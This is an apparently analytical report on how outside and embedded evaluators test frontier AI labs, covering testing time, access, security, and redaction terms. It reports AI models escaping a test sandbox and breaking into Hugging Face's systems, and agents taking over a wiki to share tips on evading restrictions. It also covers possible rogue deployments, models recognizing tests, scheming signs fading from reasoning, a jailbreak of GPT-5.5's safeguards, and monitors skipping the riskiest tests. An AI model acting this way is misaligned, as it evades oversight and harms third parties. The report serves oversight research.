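| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

There is no clear trend toward longer testing, and none of these periods reaches the 20 business days that a European code of practice considers appropriate for most such evaluations. Some testers have had longer. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, seem to have had about two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its release. Many system cards omit the length of testing, so the table may not represent the industry.

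Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research ran into this problem with Opus 4.6, which launched on February 5, 2026. Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24 and a second two days later. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

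The lab also needs time to act on the results. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model six days later. Six days might be enough to adjust a filter but is hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

### The government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with the labs. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the search for hidden backdoors in rival countries' systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall, a former Department of Energy official, would be CAISI's new director.

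The government institutes have sometimes had more access than private evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak. But government evaluators can be just as short of time. CAISI had one week to test Opus 4.6, and AISI had three working days.

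AISI's work on GPT-5.5 was impressive but incomplete. It judged the model the most capable in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.5 could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI then attacked the safeguards meant to stop the public from using these abilities. It found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards, after six hours of expert work.

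OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside red teamers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The article doesn't explain what prevented the second test. The release date would have been a poor reason, since the first test needed only six hours of expert work to find a serious flaw. If experts had spent another six hours trying and failing to break the repaired safeguards, that would have been much better evidence than the company's assurance, though not proof that the safeguards were secure.

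### Outside testing for social harms

Labs publish much less about inviting ethics researchers to test their models. OpenAI's account of outside testing lists biological weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming among the risks that independent evaluators cover. It mentions mental health only at the end, where it includes OpenAI's physician network and well-being council in a list of advisory groups. Safety researchers therefore test the model and are included in the system card, while well-being specialists are mostly asked for advice.

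Anthropic tests for some social harms. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card covers bias, user well-being, child safety and elections, but presents these as the company's own evaluations. The outside evaluation it mentions concerns AI research. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts, but did worse in long conversations about tracking and surveillance, and about influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Researchers who study stalking or state surveillance would be well placed to judge how serious the decline on tracking and surveillance is.

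Ethicists may nonetheless have tested frontier models before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, and confidentiality agreements may hide other cases. Black-box access would be enough for many tests of bias or emotional manipulation, and these tests raise fewer security problems than research on weapons. So the labs' usual objections to deeper access don't explain why they so rarely report such tests.

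### Leaks, security and staff time

Labs have good reasons to limit some kinds of access. Log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and a version without safety training could help an evaluator, or someone who stole her password, carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several labs might also accidentally pass on what she has learned.

Hurel and colleagues examine these dangers for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, in a project supported by Google. They consulted 39 experts, some of them from the labs, and rated how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft and accidental exposure. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. They rated asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results as the least dangerous overall, though even ordinary questions can help a competitor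 train a copy. The researchers describe their ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

None of the real examples cited involves an invited evaluator leaking a closed model. The closest is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta gave approved researchers the model itself, which most evaluations don't require. Other examples involve a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and a contractor that left a folder about Anthropic's training open to the public. Labs don't disclose every incident, so evaluators may have caused unreported leaks. On the public record, though, employees and contractors look at least as dangerous as evaluators.

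Many of the safeguards that Hurel and colleagues propose are routine in cybersecurity, including hardware security keys, expiring passwords, background checks, session logs, and access limited to what each test requires. For white-box work, they suggest secure enclaves, protected computing environments from which an evaluator can't remove the weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy-preserving tools like these still need to become easier to use and more efficient for very large computations. In the meantime, a lab could keep the weights on its own servers and let an evaluator run some white-box tests through an API, or it could have her work on site.

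These measures should usually be enough for AL2 access. The case for routine AL3 access is weaker because nobody has yet shown that the safeguards work at that scale, but a lab could start with one trusted evaluator and one model.

Staff time is a more ordinary constraint. Lab staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, often while they are also preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and using standard terms so that each evaluation doesn't have to be negotiated from scratch. They also point out that a model may change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer describe the version the lab releases. A lab could reduce that problem by giving evaluators early checkpoints and then a few days with the final version.

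Security concerns explain the limits on access better than the short testing periods. Extending an evaluator's API access from 10 business days to 20 adds some risk, because she has more time to extract information and a thief has more time to steal her password. But the lab can monitor her queries and close the account on an agreed date. A later release is probably the bigger drawback of the extra days.

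## Evaluators working inside the labs

An organization that tests a model shortly before release can't see how the lab trained it or what the lab's own staff have been using it for, however many days the lab allows for testing. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab, can see both. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab in March 2026, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced larger programs.

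### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its internal models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate software from the outside world. The models found a weakness in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI uses monitors to read its agents' chain of thought, and it has reported that less than 0.1% of internal activity goes unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the breach. High overall coverage can therefore still leave out the most dangerous activity.

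Other labs had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models under test got into other organizations' production systems because staff had misconfigured the test environments. One of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI reconstructing the Hugging Face breach and ended up spending six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. The agents were often unreliable and cost about $400,000. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they estimated that 10% of the activity they were investigating was missing from the transcripts. They still concluded that one of the models' main motives was to find out how the test's scoring software worked. A model could easily pick up that interest during training,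 when software scores its work and rewards high scores.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside a lab long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a monitor's alarm. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well only during the test.

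The point about timing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the breach. She would have needed to ask which tests the monitors skipped, and OpenAI would have needed to act on the answer. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March gives some reason for optimism. One METR employee spent three weeks examining part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

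Some evidence of misalignment may also disappear before release. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of written remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They warn that signs of scheming can grow during training and then vanish from the model's written reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the final version might be reassured by the absence of these signs. A lab's own tests can also miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect it in an experimental checkpoint that was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

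Apollo Research concedes that a developer knows more about its own training runs than an outsider could learn. It argues that outside specialists in scheming can make up for this by studying runs at several labs, which only works if many labs give them access.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, every frontier lab would give independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards that limit how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with something in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

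Amodei wrote that AI models were increasingly able to build their successors and that the industry, including Anthropic, had suffered a series of safety incidents. His essay appeared the week Jacob Coxon resigned. OpenAI was in trouble over Hugging Face at the time, and Nolan reports that researchers had also found an earlier episode it had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used the site to share tips on evading restrictions.

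Amodei's plan starts with the evaluators because the later steps depend on trust. If two rivals agree to limit the computing power they use for training, each will suspect the other of cheating unless an independent party can check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls embedded evaluation "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compares it to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks.

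Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI spoke in favor of the idea. But the phrase is vague, since employees such as an intern and a head of safety have different levels of access.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations gave a stricter definition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. The main exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also call for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, direct communication with the company's board, protection from retaliation, and several evaluation organizations with different expertise.

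Ten days after Altman made his promise, OpenAI published its own terms defining what the promise meant. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish.

### Seven questions for a lab and its evaluators

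Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, published their proposals the same month. They list seven questions that a lab and its evaluators need to settle before an embedded assessment begins, and they borrow many of their answers from nuclear power, banking and food inspection.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with three parts of a lab's internal use of AI. Evaluators would check whether monitors cover the riskiest activity, detect harmful behavior and alert someone in time. They would test whether sandboxes hold and whether agents have more permissions than their tasks require. They would also look for misalignment throughout a model's life, for example by testing checkpoints or checking a random sample of training tasks for ones that reward cheating. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment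 of sandboxes and permissions, although a weak sandbox let OpenAI's models out.

An evaluator would gather information by using the lab's systems, talking to its staff and reading its documents. Suppose a written policy requires someone to review every serious alert within an hour, but the logs show that weekend reviews take two days, and an engineer explains that the weekend reviewer left in March. The evaluator would need the logs to discover the delay and the conversation with the engineer to learn its cause. Charnock and colleagues want labs to grant requests for relevant information by default and give reasons for any refusal. But employees may censor themselves around an evaluator, or move sensitive conversations to channels she can't read.

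A fixed-length stay is easiest to plan, but an evaluator may run out of time just as she finds something interesting. The assessment could instead last until she has answered an agreed list of questions, or have no end date. Charnock and colleagues favor a continuous presence, because labs change their models and monitors so often that findings soon go out of date. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep a permanent presence in banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

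If continuous assessment isn't possible, someone has to decide when evaluators visit. A lab that picks the dates may choose times when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, let evaluators see more ordinary conditions, but they are hard to arrange if every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. As a stopgap, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Even then, evaluators would often depend on the lab to tell them about incidents.

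The terms of the assessment should guarantee access and protect evaluators from legal action over work within the agreed limits. They also have to protect the lab's secrets, since evaluators who work in its offices will overhear things. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting what evaluators can take offsite and making them wait before they join a competitor. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator might be a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

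They recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, with only narrow redactions. The lab would publish a reply explaining which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the lab's response when an evaluator finds something serious, and that evaluators be able to take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. They don't specify how serious a concern must be to reach that level. They also want a way to take the worst cases to government, but expect this to be difficult to arrange while labs take part voluntarily.

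These proposals are sensible and much more specific than the pledges. But even if a lab accepted all of them, its evaluators could not stop a training run. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that labs have an incentive to keep evaluators out. A lab that lets them in risks embarrassing reports, and a court may order the evaluators to hand over what they have written.

### Apollo's approach

Apollo Research has a narrower aim. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deal with loss of control from scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Under its design, evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that a developer makes. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make with confidence:

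1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The lab would detect reasoning about subversion.

Apollo's method has the advantage of making the lab commit to claims that could turn out to be false. GovAI's broader list of things to examine is probably better for finding problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. For instance, OpenAI's figure for unmonitored activity could be accurate, and an evaluator could still learn nothing from it about the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

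Some of the claims are also far easier to disprove than to confirm. One clear case disproves the claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use. But if an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempts, she can only be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, even if she overlooked nothing. If the lab's agents carry out a million tasks a month, they could still be attempting subversion nearly a thousand times a month.

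Otherwise, both proposals call for deep access and public reports, and both groups describe their recommendations as a starting point. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it was partly describing a job it wanted. In November it got that job at OpenAI, with a brief that closely follows its own four claims. Apollo therefore had a good deal of influence, as an outside organization, over what OpenAI agreed to let it examine.

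### The programs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The Accenture contract raises separate questions about payment.

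OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce, which evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (a team of six), Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Systems | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace; Amodei promised the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Resources chosen for each assessment, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records |
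| Staff contact | Amodei proposed contact broadly similar to that of internal risk-assessment teams | Discussions with relevant researchers and engineers; for Apollo Research, mainly people OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |

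In October, METR used better access to Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It drew on a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more pointed than anything in METR's short summaries for system cards, but readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a companion assessment.

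OpenAI gave each of its assessors a separate task. METR is looking for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Within the run, it can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints and records. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses that it is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

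Goodfire may do excellent work, but its role is closer to second-party evaluation than to an independent check. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

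### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz is glad the program exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He accepts that the program plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the government. But he argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised, and notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the promise.

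Other critics focus on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk properly to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

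OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description seems fair. Few outsiders have been able to sample checkpoints from a frontier lab's largest training run, and a narrow assignment can still produce an important finding. But the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. Even a junior employee can usually message a colleague without asking the company to join the conversation. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier and Altman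 had chosen to make the promise.

The restrictions matter most for problems that nobody is looking for. For example, a METR researcher might be studying the large training run while engineers on another project complain on Slack that someone switched off a monitor to save money. An employee might see the complaint, but the METR researcher would hear about it only if an approved contact thought to mention it, and it might fall outside her assignment anyway.

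OpenAI's program is better than Anthropic's in one respect. It has brought in four organizations with different methods, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommended, while Anthropic has so far announced employee-like access only for METR. If METR's staff share a blind spot, Anthropic has fewer people who could notice it.

### METR's independence from Anthropic

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Part of the evidence for this closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw.

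Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's team had started, and METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their report, but Anthropic has only promised not to remove its evaluators for that reason. Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore more accurate about the evaluators' position inside the company than about their power.

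Social ties are a problem for almost any evaluator with the right skills, because the field is small. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past connections to a lab would be impractical. They suggest disclosing conflicts, rotating evaluators between reviews and having colleagues outside the lab check the findings. Rotation might help most with friendships that form during a long stay, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the lab's systems work.

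### Social and ethical harms

None of the work announced for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire or Transluce is mainly about bias, privacy, labor or emotional dependence. Transluce comes closest because it is reviewing OpenAI's tests for manipulation and has separately announced an evaluation about mental health. But its six-week assignment at OpenAI is to review alignment tests, which leaves little time for anything else.

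Ethics researchers have shown interest in evaluating AI from inside the labs. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter include Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Mitch Prinstein, who studies technology and brain development. The signatories asked labs to let evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm and to embed organizations that cover a range of risks. So far, the labs have chosen risks closer to those that prompted the pledges, such as rogue agents and AI that speeds up its own development.

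The evaluators already inside the labs cannot simply add social harms to what they test for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise matters as well as their access. A team that is good at detecting sabotage may not know how to tell healthy attachment to a chatbot from dependence.

Apollo's method could work well for ethics researchers, though. A lab might claim, for example, that its training did not reward a chatbot for discouraging lonely users from ending conversations. To check this, a psychologist with embedded access could compare checkpoints, read the instructions given to the people who rated answers, and ask the product team whether it had rewarded longer sessions. She could do most of this without seeing any real conversations.

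To find out how many users the behavior affects, a psychologist would need records of ordinary use, which is customer data that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows labs to withhold. Charnock and colleagues describe a technique that might get around this. To look for misalignment, an AI model grades large numbers of transcripts and reports overall rates, while people read only a small sample. A lab could have a model apply the psychologist's grading instructions and give her the totals, along with a sample from users who had agreed to take part. She would still need to check the model's grades against clinicians' judgments.

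## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator who finds a serious problem inside a lab may not be free to tell anyone about it. Her contract usually settles this before she starts work, when neither side knows what she will find.

An outside evaluator will normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep the company's secrets. The company may also have a right to read her report before publication. An approval right lets it hold back the whole report. A redaction right lets it remove non-public information, but it has to let her publish the rest. Sometimes it gets only a courtesy copy so that it can point out errors, and she decides whether to correct them.

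An evaluator can also negotiate the right to tell readers that the company removed something and how much her conclusions depended on it. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights. The contract may also name someone to hear disputes, such as a committee of the company's board.

The table compares four arrangements from 2026. The earliest produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

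| Arrangement | What the company could keep out | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | Any non-public information about itself, and it could leave without explanation | Which redactions mattered a great deal to the conclusions, in METR's judgment |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Any conclusion that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had to approve the report |
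| METR's study of research at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody could confirm | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

### Vetoes and silent exits

OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR explained in a footnote that they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

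An informal understanding is least useful when the two sides disagree. This one was barely tested, because METR's main findings were reassuring. If the benchmark scores OpenAI supplied had instead suggested that the model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would have had a motive to block that conclusion and, as long as the scores were secret, the legal power to do it.

METR had obtained better terms for the Frontier Risk Report a month earlier. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report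 that no company could veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, though not ones that could withstand serious countermeasures. No company would want that conclusion publicized, so the process did allow METR to publish unwelcome findings.

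The weakest term of METR's project let a company leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. If six companies joined such a project and the two with the worst monitoring withdrew after reading their private reports, the public report would cover only the four better companies. Readers might then conclude that the industry monitors its agents fairly well. METR named four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and withdrew.

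METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution. Leaving out comparisons between companies harms the public more, because a legislator or a large customer would particularly want to know which company watches its agents least carefully. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was a fair description in May, but it may be less true since the September pledges, because a lab that has promised outside evaluation needs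 someone credible to do it.

### METR's study of research at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Outside evidence on such questions is rare. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has had to learn about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies.

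The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

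Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. In the example,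 the score could therefore be rising by as little as 11 points a year, which is hardly an acceleration, or by as much as 29.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a company now working at twice its old pace would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR considers this split very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about it.

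### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

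| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | The index estimate, its confidence interval and the results under other assumptions | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, and the hidden evidence METR also considered |
| AI accounts for most of the acceleration | METR's reasoning and some remarks by staff | Part of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other explanations |
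| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion itself | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The last row relies on Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. The gap in this row is probably the most damaging of the three. Readers who want to know what will happen next year need to know what might slow the company down, such as a shortage of chips or of good ideas for experiments, and they can't see how METR ruled these out.

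The first conclusion has better public support. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models make that explanation much harder to believe. So even with the redactions, the public learned something from the study that it could not have worked out from product launches.

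METR also published a lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4 instead of 1.9, from an analysis that included models from all developers. It suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A reader who finds neither explanation convincing might prefer 1.4. METR has seen other evidence that might change her mind, but she can't examine it, so she has to either defer to METR or ignore that evidence.

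METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, which makes it harder to defer. Some members of the METR team dissented, and outsiders can't judge whether they had the better argument.

Redaction can also leave the weaker evidence public. For instance, readers can still see that Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

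METR did make one important private judgment public. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version said it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor.

### What employees tell an evaluator

Under its agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

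Suppose an engineer tells one of Apollo's researchers that a monitor was off for a weekend during training. The researcher asks OpenAI to confirm this, and OpenAI declines. If she can find the gap in the monitoring records herself, she no longer needs OpenAI's attestation, although OpenAI might ask her to redact the records as confidential. If she can't find it, she can report that OpenAI refused to attest to something relevant to its monitoring, but not what the engineer told her.

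Some rule like this is reasonable, because the engineer may be thinking of the wrong weekend or repeating gossip, and a company should have a chance to correct a mistake before it appears in a public report. But checking a remark doesn't require giving the company a veto. The evaluator could print the remark as one employee's unconfirmed account, next to OpenAI's denial, as a newspaper might. The actual rule hinders her most when the only evidence is in people's memories, for example when a manager ignored a warning that nobody wrote down.

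Apollo's terms on redaction are better. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can cite that limit if it disputes a request. OpenAI could still find a confidentiality reason to have an unfavorable finding removed, since much of what Apollo sees will be confidential.

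Apollo seems to have already used its right to discuss the limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definite finding. Such a warning is more useful early in a four-month project than in the final report, because OpenAI still has time to widen access.

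Under the terms of its own six weeks at OpenAI, Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. In exchange, it has a stronger position inside the company than the other published terms describe. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disputes a redaction.

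Transluce's announcement mentions no way for evaluators to take concerns to a government. The committee might well act on an alarming report, and OpenAI calls it independent, but it oversees the company whose secrets are in dispute. An evaluator who thought the committee had made a dangerous mistake would have no one else to appeal to under the terms Transluce describes.

### The labs' reasons for confidentiality

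Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Anthropic said the redactions to the November study removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This argument has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. If a study identified the change in training methods that had sped up research the most, every competitor would read it, and the race that worries Dario Amodei would get faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in similar terms but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

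Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to give access. METR sees value in developers being able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and thinks it is reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental disclosures. An engineer will probably speak less freely if she expects every example to appear online. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November study but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no study.

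The same redaction can protect the public from a faster AI race and protect Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when the study came out. Nothing published suggests that this influenced the redactions, but it is a reason to want someone outside the company to check them.

### The case for publishing the evidence

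One of the best arguments against relying on evaluators' judgment comes from Cotra (2026), a member of METR's own staff, who wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity six weeks before the Anthropic study appeared. She thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust them to answer a hard scientific question correctly. The scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view.

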